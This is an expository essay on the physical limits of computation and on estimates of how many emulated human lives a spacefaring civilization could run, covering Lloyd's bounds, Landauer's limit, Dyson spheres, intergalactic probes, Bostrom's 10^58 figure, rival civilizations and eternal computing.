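# How much computation, and how many digital lives, could a spacefaring civilization have?

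## How much computing do the laws of physics allow?

The laws of physics limit how fast a machine can process information and how much it can store. Physicists have studied these limits since the middle of the twentieth century, and philosophers who write about the long-term future have since used the results to estimate how many minds a spacefaring civilization could run on its computers. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the big bang, however its matter was arranged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that if our descendants settle other galaxies, they could feasibly run 10^58 human lives as computer emulations. He meant this estimate to err on the low side.

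A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between 0 and 1, and an operation (op) is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit. People who build supercomputers usually count floating-point operations (FLOPs) instead, which are sums and products of numbers with a decimal point. The two counts are not interchangeable because one FLOP takes many bit operations. The number 10^120 is a 1 followed by 120 zeros, and each step in the exponent is another factor of ten, so 10^58 is smaller than 10^120 by a factor of 10^62. A whole-brain emulation, the kind of digital life in Bostrom's figure, is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Dividing the number of available operations by the number needed to emulate one life gives the number of possible lives.

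### Energy limits speed

To flip a bit, a physical system has to move between two states that a measurement can distinguish with certainty, which quantum theory calls orthogonal states. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved that this takes at least πħ/2E seconds, where E is the system's average energy in joules above its lowest possible energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, a limit known as the Margolus-Levitin bound.

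The proof treats a quantum state as a sum of parts with definite energies E_n, each turning like a clock hand at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is S = Σ|c_n|^2 e^(−iE_n t/ħ), where |c_n|^2 is the weight of each part. The two states are orthogonal when S is zero. Margolus and Levitin used the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for x ≥ 0 to show that the real part of S is at least 1 − 2Et/πħ plus a multiple of the imaginary part. When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so t ≥ πħ/2E.

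One joule therefore allows at most 6×10^33 flips per second in a system that swings back and forth between two states. For a system that passes through a long series of distinct states, the maximum is half that. Splitting the energy among many gates doesn't change the total rate, since each gate slows down in proportion. Few systems reach the bound. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all those that do. A system with some probability of being in each of its possible states is never one of them.

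A quantum computer could perform many more operations than the number of distinguishable (orthogonal) states it passes through. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a design whose step counter is a wave spread over about as many steps as the program has gates. Idle steps before and after the program let the wave start ahead of the first gate and end beyond the last. As the wave moves, it overlaps heavily with its earlier state, so the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states however long the program is. The whole program takes about as long as the bound requires for a single flip.

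Jordan does not conclude that computing speed is unlimited. To run ever faster at a fixed energy, this machine would need ever stronger forces between its parts, and whether it could survive noise was an open question. A limit on how densely bits can be packed, together with the speed of light, would again cap computing speed. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) also holds that realistic bounds need such extra assumptions. So the figures Lloyd derives from energy alone are ceilings on distinguishable changes, and they limit computing only if each operation requires one such change, as it does in ordinary computers.

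### One kilogram at the limit

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the bound to a computer he called the "ultimate laptop", which has one kilogram of matter in one litre. By E = mc^2, a kilogram holds 9×10^16 joules. If the machine used all of that energy to compute, it would perform 5.4×10^50 bit operations per second.

Memory has a separate limit, set by entropy. A system with W distinguishable states can store log2 W bits. Its entropy S is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so its capacity is S/(k ln 2) bits. To find the most that a kilogram of matter could store in a litre, Lloyd treated it as pure radiation, which would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and could store 2×10^31 bits.

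Nobody could use such a machine. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and someone would have to control every particle in it. Errors are an even bigger problem, because correcting one means expelling a garbled bit as heat, and the surface of a one-litre box can radiate only so many bits per second. The laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that rate, Lloyd calculates that 4×10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's output.

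Matter can do less computing if it isn't converted to energy. Lloyd assumed that each of the roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei in a kilogram stores one bit, and that ordinary electromagnetic forces flip each bit 10^15 times a second. That gives 10^40 operations per second, which is 10^10 times below the ceiling. Even this machine would need a way to get data in and out, and going through 10^23 bits one at a time, at 10^12 bits per second, takes thousands of years.

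Compressing the kilogram further does not make it compute faster, because its maximum speed depends only on its energy. As a black hole, it could still perform 5.4×10^50 operations per second, but on far fewer bits (4×10^16), and it would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, doubt that anyone could program one. The number of operations a black hole can perform in its lifetime grows as the fourth power of its mass, but its storage grows only as the square, so errors would overwhelm the memory unless they were extraordinarily rare.

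### Where 10^120 comes from

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, then applied the same reasoning to everything in view. Light has had a time t, the age of the universe, in which to reach us, so the visible region is roughly ct in radius and c^3t^3 in volume. If matter has density ρ, its energy per unit volume is ρc^2, and the region holds about ρc^5t^3. Division by ħ gives operations per second. Multiplication by t gives the total:

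ops ≈ ρc^5t^4/ħ

The last step is simple because matter in an expanding region keeps roughly the same energy, and in Lloyd's model matter has dominated the universe's energy for most of cosmic history.

The universe is also close to its critical density, the density at which expansion only just goes on for ever, and that is roughly 1/Gt^2, where G is the gravitational constant. Putting this in place of ρ removes the density from the formula:

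ops ≈ t^2c^5/Għ = (t/t_P)^2

Here t_P is the Planck time, 5.4×10^-44 seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects are equally important. The total grows as the square of the universe's age because operations accumulate and more matter becomes observable over time.

Lloyd used a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, or 3.2×10^17 seconds. With those inputs the first formula gives 2×10^119 and the second 3×10^121. The whole difference, a factor of about 150, comes from the density, since 1/Gt^2 is 1.5×10^-25 kilograms per cubic metre. Lloyd acknowledged that the derivation drops factors such as 2 and π throughout. Restoring them all gives 10^123, so the figure 10^120 is too imprecise to support an argument that depends on a factor of a thousand.

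The universe's memory can be estimated in the same way as the laptop's. If all the matter were turned into radiation, its entropy would correspond to about 10^90 bits, roughly the number of operations raised to the power 3/4. Storing that much would take every degree of freedom of every particle. Gravity might add more. According to the holographic principle, a conjecture about quantum gravity, the most information a region can hold is proportional to its surface area, at about one bit per square Planck length (a Planck length is the distance light travels in a Planck time). For the visible universe, that comes to (t/t_P)^2 again, or 10^120 bits. This larger figure is much less certain than 10^90 because physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity.

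For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all the computers built by 2002 had performed at most about 2×10^31 operations. A hard problem could still use up 10^120 operations, and how large a problem they could solve depends heavily on the algorithm. They would be enough to factor a number a million bits long with the standard classical method, or one 10^60 bits long with Shor's algorithm, which runs on quantum computers.

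Lloyd offered three readings of the result. It is an upper bound on all the computing that matter can have done so far. It is also a lower bound on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly, because the simulator must have at least as many bits and take at least as many steps as the universe. Finally, if we regard the universe as a computer, the result is how much computation it has done. Most of that "computation" would be particles moving and colliding, which Lloyd describes as the universe computing "its own dynamical evolution".

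In Edge's *The Computational Universe*, Lloyd recalls that the idea of a computing universe drew "hate mail" from famous scientists and angry letters to the journal. Lloyd argues that any physical system registers information by existing and transforms it by changing. Critics want "computation" to mean more than that, and Lloyd concedes that a lump that just sits there also computes by Lloyd's definition. The dispute is mostly about the word and doesn't change the number. Estimates of what a civilization could do need only the upper bound, and Lloyd's longer preprint, *Computational capacity of the universe*, says that humanity's computing power will probably always stay far below it.

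### Erasing a bit costs heat

The Margolus-Levitin bound concerns the energy a machine must hold while it works, which it does not have to lose. The energy can flow from a battery to a logic gate and back again afterwards. A civilization has to keep replacing only the energy that turns into heat, which is subject to another limit.

In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release a certain minimum of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer corrected this in 1961. Only operations that destroy information must release heat. AND, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one, so the lost information must end up in the random motion of the surroundings. The least energy that a machine must dissipate to erase one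 bit, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. This is 2.9×10^-21 joules at room temperature (300 K) and a tenth of that at 30 K.

A computer can in principle avoid the minimum heat of erasing bits by never erasing any. For example, the Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in steps that can be undone, which is called reversible computation.

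Noise makes some erasure necessary again. When a bit flips by accident, the machine has to detect the error and remove it, which erases information. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that this erases about ε log(1/ε) bits per operation, where ε is the error rate. However small ε is, the total grows in proportion to the length of the computation, but it can still average far less than one bit per operation. At one error in ten billion operations, the average is only about 3×10^-9 bits.

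### The output of one star

The Sun radiates 3.8×10^26 watts. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around a star that captures most of its light, could put nearly all of that power into computing. At the Landauer limit for 300 K, this would allow about 1.3×10^47 bit erasures per second. The Margolus-Levitin bound for the Sun's entire mass would be about 10^81 operations per second, but that bound is based on the total energy a system contains, and heat would limit a civilization living on starlight to a far lower rate.

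The best-known design for a computer of this size is the Matrioshka brain, which Robert Bradbury proposed in the late 1990s and named after the Russian nesting dolls. It consists of nested Dyson spheres. The inner shells run hot, and each outer shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) argued that this design was better than the older idea of a "Jupiter brain", a single computer the size of a planet. A computer of that size would melt if it took in all of a star's power, and it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

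Bradbury estimated that a Matrioshka brain could perform about 10^42 operations per second. On the Sun's power, that allows 4×10^-16 joules for each operation. If these are single bit operations, each uses over 100,000 times the Landauer limit. If they are whole processor instructions, each made of many bit operations, the design is closer to the limit. Either way, Bradbury's figure assumes hardware well short of perfect. The student paper *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017) assumed even less efficient hardware. It gave the structure 9×10^18 times the power of that year's fastest supercomputer, which at that machine's efficiency means roughly 10^36 FLOPs per second. It also found that building the structure would take more material than is now available.

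In a December 1999 mailing-list thread, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, the computer engineer Wei Dai called the nested design highly inefficient thermodynamically. One possible reason is that, by Landauer's formula, a joule can erase six times as many bits at 50 K as at 300 K, so a hot inner shell uses up energy that could have erased more bits in a cold outer one. But cold machines have to be large. A shell that gives off all the Sun's power at 300 K needs a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and light takes half an hour to cross it. At 50 K the shell has to be 36 times as wide, and the crossing takes about 17 hours.

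### Heat, delay and wiring

Anders Sandberg's *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999) examines these trade-offs. One of its designs, "Zeus", is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material, mainly reversible circuits and molecular storage, inside a radiation shield. The links between processors fill more than 99.9% of the volume, even when only one connection in a hundred is long-range.

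Sandberg returned to planet-sized computers in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. Its calculation of signal delay starts from the human brain, which can act as a single unit because a message crosses it in about the time a neuron takes to fire. A machine with the same property and parts that work in nanosecond cycles can be only centimetres across. One with a radius of 6,000 kilometres would have to run at 25 cycles a second. Larger or faster machines are possible, but they would behave more like the internet than like a single processor.

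Heat sets a tighter limit. A solid sphere that cools only by radiating heat has a maximum radius of 3σT^4/P, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, which relates a body's temperature to the heat it radiates, T is the sphere's surface temperature, and P is the heat it produces per cubic metre. Sandberg set T at 3,600 K, above which molecular matter melts. At that temperature, the largest sphere has a radius of 29 centimetres with the power density of a present-day chip and 2 kilometres with that of a human brain.

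A computer can be larger if it runs more slowly, because it then produces less heat. Sandberg's example uses quantum-dot logic, in which heat falls as the square of the speed. At full speed, the largest possible sphere has a radius of 470 metres. At 3% of full speed, it gives off a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre and can grow to a radius of 470 kilometres. Each part does less, but the machine is so much larger that its total output rises. Pumped coolant also helps, but it takes up space. In a one-kilometre machine, processors would fill only about a thousandth of the volume at full speed, compared with 86% at 3% speed. Sandberg concludes that Jupiter-sized computers are "tough", that asteroid-sized ones are far easier, and that anything the size of a planet would be either a reversible computer or mostly storage.

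### Hardware in 2026

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10^12 FLOPs per joule as a representative figure for current AI hardware in real use. Nvidia's B200 chip reaches about 4×10^12 at its advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic, before losses to memory traffic, cooling and idle time. El Capitan, a supercomputer for scientific work at much higher precision, sustains 5.9×10^10.

The Landauer limit at 300 K allows 3.5×10^20 bit erasures per joule, more than eight orders of magnitude above the number of useful FLOPs per joule on current hardware. Sharma warns that bit erasures and FLOPs are different quantities. For a fairer comparison, Reilly and Lloyd report that a modern transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per logical operation, some 35,000 times the Landauer limit. The remaining factor of 10,000 arises because a useful FLOP takes many bit operations and because moving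 data uses energy. Better circuits and better architecture could each close part of the gap, but only reversible logic could go below the Landauer limit.

Sharma estimates that the human brain, which runs on 20 watts, performs between 5×10^13 and 5×10^15 operations per joule, making it 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as 2026 hardware. The range is wide because neuroscientists disagree about what counts as an operation in a brain, and estimates of its speed run from 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second. At the middle value of 10^16, a Dyson sphere full of 2026 hardware, performing 3.8×10^38 FLOPs per second, would match the raw processing of about 4×10^22 human brains. Sharma is comparing only computing power and doesn't claim that so many FLOPs would amount to a mind.

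## How much of the universe could one civilization reach, and how many lives could it run there?

How much computation a civilization can run depends on how many stars it can reach. Space is expanding, and the expansion has been speeding up for about six billion years. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups, such as our own Local Group of 55 galaxies, but the gaps between groups keep growing. According to the standard cosmological model, space is filled with "dark energy" that doesn't thin out as space expands, so the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

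Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far anyone could travel under these conditions. Let a(t) be the scale factor, the size of space at time t relative to today. In a short time dt, light crosses a distance c dt, which is c dt/a(t) on today's scale. Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, these steps shrink so quickly that their sum is finite even over endless time. Light that set out at the big bang can never get farther than 62.9 billion light years, measured on today's scale. It has covered 46.4 billion light years so far, which is the radius of the observable universe. A signal leaving Earth now can never get farther than the remaining 16.5 billion light years, and Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe.

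The affectable universe, the part we could still reach or influence, has less than 5% of the volume of the observable universe. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the regions of space we can observe. We can see the others only because their light set out long ago, and nothing we send now will ever reach them. In about 150 billion years, even the galaxy groups nearest to ours will be out of reach.

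These limits hold only if dark energy is constant or nearly so. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. Outside that range, the future would be very different. The measurements Ord relied on put w within about 10% of −1, so it could be slightly above or below −1.

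### Launching the probes

To assess whether a civilization could make the trip, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assumed in *Eternity in six hours* that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task. An acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak, so they supposed that a 30-gram machine, including its AI and manipulator arms, could land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever else was needed. Engineers call such self-copying spacecraft von Neumann probes.

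The power to launch them would come from a Dyson swarm built from the planet Mercury. Work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the power would go to launching material into space, where factories would take five years to turn half of it into new collectors. These would beam power back to the mine, so the swarm would grow exponentially. Dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

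Electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, which would then need fuel only to stop. Even stopping takes a lot of fuel, because a rocket's starting mass rises exponentially with the speed it has to lose. To deliver 30 grams, Armstrong and Sandberg allow 35 tonnes for a fission rocket slowing from 50% of light speed, 15 tonnes for a fusion rocket slowing from 80%, and 5 kilograms for an antimatter rocket slowing from 99%. At 99%, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy the probe, so they assume 40 probes per galaxy instead of two. Sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take half an hour of the Sun's output with fission, a little over two hours with antimatter and six hours with fusion.

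Armstrong and Sandberg call fission perhaps the least conservative part of the design. They assume that the rocket extracts 90% of the theoretically available energy, while current reactor designs could reach a little over 50%. At 50%, their rocket equation gives a probe of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 35, and the launches take two days instead of half an hour. The 30-gram payload is a bolder guess. If it has to weigh 500 tonnes, like a self-copying probe designed in 1980, the launches take between about 900 and 11,000 years, which is still very short compared with the journey.

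Dust is harder to assess. Each probe must fold up to a cross-section of one square centimetre for the crossing, and our galaxy may contain too much dust to launch from the Sun, in which case the probes would need staging points outside the galaxy. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group guide, reports Sandberg's suggestion to measure the large particles between galaxies more precisely. The machinery must also work after billions of years in transit, which engineers have no way to test.

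A follow-up paper, *Space races*, describes the 2013 design as an existence proof that was not optimized for speed. It also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that competition could push settlers to use more and more of their resources on further expansion, leaving less for running minds. Beren (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, points out that the earlier work also leaves a gap about what the probes would do on arrival and how they could send matter or energy back.

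### Why the galaxy counts differ

Armstrong and Sandberg count 4.13×10^9 reachable galaxies at 99% of light speed, about a fifth of Ord's 20 billion. Part of the gap comes from galaxy density. Armstrong and Sandberg count bright galaxies, about 0.0004 per cubic million light years, while Ord uses 0.0009. The rest comes from how the probes travel. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so expansion gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord's simple rule multiplies the distance light can reach by the craft's fraction of light speed. It applies to craft that hold their speed, either with engines or by stopping often to relaunch.

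| Launch speed | Coasting: distance (billion light years) | Coasting: galaxies (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Constant speed: distance (billion light years) | Constant speed: galaxies at Ord's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 4.0 | 1.16×10^8 | 8.3 | 2.2×10^9 |
| 80% of c | 7.6 | 7.62×10^8 | 13.2 | 9.0×10^9 |
| 99% of c | 13.3 | 4.13×10^9 | 16.3 | 1.7×10^10 |

At 99% of the speed of light, galaxy density and travel method affect the number of reachable galaxies about equally. At 50%, coasting alone cuts that number by a factor of eight, because it halves the distance travelled and volume is proportional to the cube of distance.

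### From stars to lives

Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives in *Superintelligence* (2014) starts with the number of stars a civilization could reach, which is 6×10^18 if it travels at 50% of light speed and 2×10^20 at 99%. These figures match Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts if each galaxy has about 5×10^10 stars. Ord gives a higher estimate of 10^21 to 10^23 stars in the affectable universe.

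Bostrom first counts biological lives. He assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, that is 10^16 lives per planet, or about 10^35 lives across 2×10^19 planets. People could also live in O'Neill cylinders, large rotating space habitats built from dismantled planets and other matter. Bostrom estimates that these would raise the total to perhaps 10^43.

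The digital figure depends on energy. Bostrom gives each star a Dyson sphere and computers that run close to the Landauer limit, which yields about 10^47 operations per second, as the output of one star at room temperature allows. A star shines for about 10^18 seconds, or 32 billion years. An emulated brain needs 10^18 operations per second, so a century of emulated life, which is 3×10^9 seconds, costs roughly 10^27 operations. The rest is multiplication and division:

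10^47 ops per second × 10^20 stars = 10^67 ops per second

10^67 ops per second × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 ops

10^85 ops ÷ 10^27 ops per life = 10^58 lives

Bostrom presents this estimate as a lower bound, but some of its inputs are generous. By Ord's figures, the average star has half the Sun's mass and radiates less than 0.1% of that mass as light. That gives at most 9×10^43 joules per star, about a third of the energy needed to run 10^47 operations per second for 10^18 seconds. Travel time also matters, because half of the reachable galaxies are more than 30 billion years away even at light speed, and many of today's stars will have burnt out before anyone arrives.

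But starlight is only a small part of a star's energy. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilization that could use this energy would more than make up the shortfall. Bostrom also leaves out reversible computing and the gains from waiting for the universe to cool. These omissions make "lower bound" a fair description of the energy, provided that the hardware comes close to the Landauer limit.

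### Changing the inputs

The computation needed to run a brain is the least certain input. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second to get 10^16, a hundredth of Bostrom's 10^18. It calls this a "handwavy estimate" and questions whether 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse. Sharma's range, 10^15 to 10^17, is also below Bostrom's figure. These figures describe how much processing a brain does, but copying a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour could take much more. Each tenfold increase in the computation needed per brain divides the final number of lives by ten.

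The 10^47 operations per star are bit erasures, but the 10^18 per brain may be floating-point operations (FLOPs), as in an ordinary computer simulation. If each FLOP still used 10,000 times as much energy as a single logical operation, as it does on current hardware, the total would fall to 10^54.

| Change to Bostrom's inputs | Resulting number of lives |
|---|---|
| None | 10^58 |
| Brain needs 10^15 ops per second | 10^61 |
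| Brain needs 10^16 ops per second | 10^60 |
| Galaxy count of 1.7×10^10, at constant speed | 4×10^58 |
| Probes coast from 50% of light speed | 3×10^56 |
| Each brain operation takes 10^4 bit erasures | 10^54 |
| Every star runs 2026 hardware, at 10^12 FLOPs per joule | about 10^49 |

Arbital's own total combines several of these changes. It assumes that 4×10^20 stars each power 10^42 operations per second, Bradbury's estimate for a Matrioshka brain, for a billion years. The result is at least 10^54 years of human-equivalent life, or 10^52 lives of a century each. That is a millionth of Bostrom's figure, but a billion times as many lives as the space habitats could hold. Even with 2026 chips, digital lives would outnumber biological ones by about a million to one.

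These are all estimates of what a civilization could do if it tried. An expected number of future lives would also have to include the chance that it never gets that far or prefers to do something else. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, found no serious earlier attempt to calculate such a number and named Bostrom's figures as perhaps the closest.

### What counts as a life

Bostrom stipulates that the emulations "live rich and happy lives" in virtual environments. This assumes that a computer model of a brain is conscious, which cannot be shown by calculating energy. If such models have no experiences, the number of digital lives is zero and the estimate falls to 10^43 or 10^35. There is even less evidence that other kinds of digital mind would be conscious, since they, unlike emulations, do not copy a brain that was. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and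 Superintelligent AI*, call it "quite unclear" how sophisticated an artificial agent can become before it is sentient in a way that matters morally.

What counts as one life is partly a convention. Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital minds could be copied easily, run at different speeds, repeat exactly and live indefinitely. Speed doesn't affect the total, because a mind that runs twice as fast experiences a century in half the time but uses the same number of operations. Lifespan changes only how we divide the total: 10^58 lives of a century could equally be 10^55 lives of 100,000 years. Repetition is harder to settle. Two identical runs of a life count as two lives in Bostrom's arithmetic, but someone who thinks the second run adds nothing would count only distinct lives, and nobody has estimated how many of those there could be.

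### Sharing the universe with others

Bostrom's total assumes that no other civilization exists in the observable universe. The best evidence for this is that nobody has come here. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their travel calculation to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. They found 2.6 million galaxies for probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light.

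An empty sky is weaker evidence against other spacefaring civilizations than it seems. Ord shows that if a civilization spreads at half the speed of light, its frontier is already halfway to us when we first see it. Faster civilizations would give us less warning, so we would be least likely to have noticed the fastest ones.

Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled a universe that many civilizations divide between them. They define a "grabby" civilization as one that expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts until another displaces it. No new grabby civilization can arise inside its territory. The model's three inputs are how often grabby civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and how many "hard steps" separate dead matter from such a civilization. A hard step, such as perhaps the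 origin of life, would usually take a very long time. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

On this power law alone, most civilizations should arise far in the future, around stars that burn for trillions of years, so it is odd that we are here this early. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations eventually fill the available space and prevent new ones from appearing, so any civilization that does appear must do so before then. This explanation depends on hard steps being real, an idea that Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes other researchers have forcefully challenged.

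Kipping's own model does without hard steps. It builds on work by Jay Olson, who in 2015 published the first calculation of this kind to allow for cosmic expansion. In Olson's model, civilizations appear at some rate throughout space, spread outward in spheres and, after a delay, turn part of the matter around them into radiation. Kipping keeps only the appearance rate per galaxy (λ), the speed of spread and the earliest possible starting date. A galaxy is still empty if no civilization has arisen in it and no wave from elsewhere has arrived. If both happen at random, the share of galaxies already filled is

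f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where k depends on the speed and the starting date. Suppose that civilizations could start to appear when the universe was 4.5 billion years old, as long after the big bang as the Earth has existed. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full today if just one galaxy in a million had ever produced a spreading civilization. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough, or one star in 10^20. The step from half full to 99.9% full takes only ten times as many starting points.

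If rival civilizations are as rare as these figures assume, they would lower the exponent in Bostrom's total by one or two, and more common rivals would lower it further. At Kipping's galaxy density, the affectable universe holds about 5 billion galaxies. If near-light-speed civilizations have filled half of space, an equal split gives each about a billion galaxies, a fifth of what it could have reached alone. At 99.9% full, the equal share is a fiftieth. A latecomer such as humanity would probably get less than an equal share. At a tenth of light speed, the share is only about a million galaxies, mostly because even a lone civilization travelling that slowly would reach only a thousandth as many. The same reasoning applies to grabby aliens, whose shares depend on how often they appear and how fast they spread.

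This reduces what our descendants could have, but it need not reduce the total number of lives in the universe, because the other galaxies would be in use. Whether that counts as a loss depends on what their owners do with them.

### What our own existence can tell us

How likely we should think such rivals are depends partly on how to reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Civilizations like ours can arise only in parts of space that nobody has filled, so we would find ourselves in an empty region whether the universe was nearly empty or nearly full. Kipping concludes that, under this assumption, our existence alone is almost no evidence about how full the universe is.

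The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Kipping supposes that observers like us arise in proportion to λ and survive only in unfilled space, so their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This number is largest when kλ = 1, at which point about 63% of the universe is already full. If civilizations expand at close to the speed of light, an equal share would then be about an eighth of what a lone civilization could reach. Kipping describes the weighting as heuristic, and it applies only to the present day because the model leaves out the ageing of stars.

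SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, a much bigger threat to the total. About 10^11 people have been born so far. If humanity and its digital descendants will number 10^58, a randomly chosen member of that population has a one in 10^47 chance of being among the first 10^11. A much smaller total would make our early position far less surprising, so SSA shifts probability towards smaller totals. SIA cancels this shift because it favours larger populations in advance by exactly the same factor. Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right. Newberry leaves the Doomsday Argument out of the central estimate of future lives but accepts that it could change the result.

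## Could a patient civilization compute far more, or without end?

Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives assumes computers running at about room temperature while the stars still shine. A joule can erase more bits in colder surroundings, and the universe cools as it expands, so a civilization that slowed down or waited might do far more computing with the same energy. Physicists disagree about how much more, and about whether the total could be infinite.

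### Slowing down for ever

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson considered a universe that expands and cools forever. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a brain is organized, not on what it is made of, so life could move into whatever material suits the cold. Under his scaling hypothesis, an exact copy of a creature, built to work at half the temperature, would live and think at half the speed and notice no difference. Nobody can test this yet, though it fits how time and energy enter the equations of quantum theory.

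A creature then experiences time at a rate proportional to its temperature, T. Each moment of consciousness produces a fixed amount of entropy, about 10^23 bits for a human being, and the energy needed to get rid of that entropy is also proportional to T. The power that life uses is therefore proportional to T^2. At half the temperature, a creature has half as many thoughts per second on a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy.

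Cooling alone doesn't make life endless, because of waste heat. The most heat that a body with a given number of electrons can radiate falls as T^3, faster than the heat it produces, so below some temperature it would cook itself. Dyson's solution was hibernation. Life would be active for only a fraction g of the time but would radiate heat all the time. Suppose that T and g both fall in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the age of the universe. Then

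experienced time ∝ ∫ gT dt ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt

energy used ∝ ∫ gT^2 dt ∝ ∫ t^(−3α) dt

Experienced time grows without limit if α is below 1/2, and the energy used stays finite if α is above 1/3, so any value in between gives endless experience on a finite store of energy. With α = 3/8, the value Dyson chose, a civilization's total experience doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times older. A society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about 6×10^30 joules, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

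According to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that if a universe stops expanding and collapses, a civilization could settle all of it and steer the collapse to extract enough energy to live for ever. The time before the final crunch would be finite, but thought would speed up so much that the inhabitants experienced no end. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point. Dyson had calculated that life in a collapsing universe would need infinite energy even for a finite amount of experience, so Tipler's proposal works only if the collapse supplies energy without limit. It also needs a universe that collapses, but in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of ours is speeding up. If dark energy is constant, the expansion will never reverse.

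### A limit to the cold

Constant dark energy defeats Dyson's plan too. In 1999, Krauss and Starkman pointed out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a universe with constant dark energy never cools completely. It has a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and quantum theory implies that such a horizon fills space with faint radiation, much as a black hole does. The radiation stays at the de Sitter temperature, ħH/2πk, where H is the rate at which space expands. This is about 2.7×10^-30 K. Keeping a machine colder than that takes a refrigerator, which itself uses energy. Every moment of consciousness therefore requires some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy can support only a finite number of moments.

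Krauss and Starkman argue that life must end in any universe that keeps expanding. A hibernating civilization needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A machine of fixed size also has an energy gap between its lowest state and the next. Once the thermal energy falls far below that gap, the machine can no longer absorb or emit energy, so it stops. They add that these limits may take more than 10^50 years to matter.

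In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson replied that the argument about energy gaps holds for digital life, which stores information in separate states, but not for analogue life, which uses continuous quantities. His example is a cloud of electrically charged dust grains that exchange signals. As the cloud cools it can spread out, and the number of states open to each grain keeps rising, so no fixed energy gap ever stops it. The de Sitter temperature still limits both kinds of life, however, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013), citing Dyson's later writing, notes that hibernation fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Dyson's reply also doesn't apply to emulated brains, because they are digital.

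Reversible computation does not avoid the problem, even though a machine that erases nothing has no minimum energy use. Krauss and Starkman argue that finite matter means finite memory, so a civilization must erase old records to make room for new ones or else only reshuffle the same data. It must also erase data to correct errors. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that heat can flip a stored bit and that quantum tunnelling can flip it even in the deepest cold. Heavier bits make tunnelling extremely rare but never impossible, so over endless time error correction needs unlimited energy, and the supply runs out.

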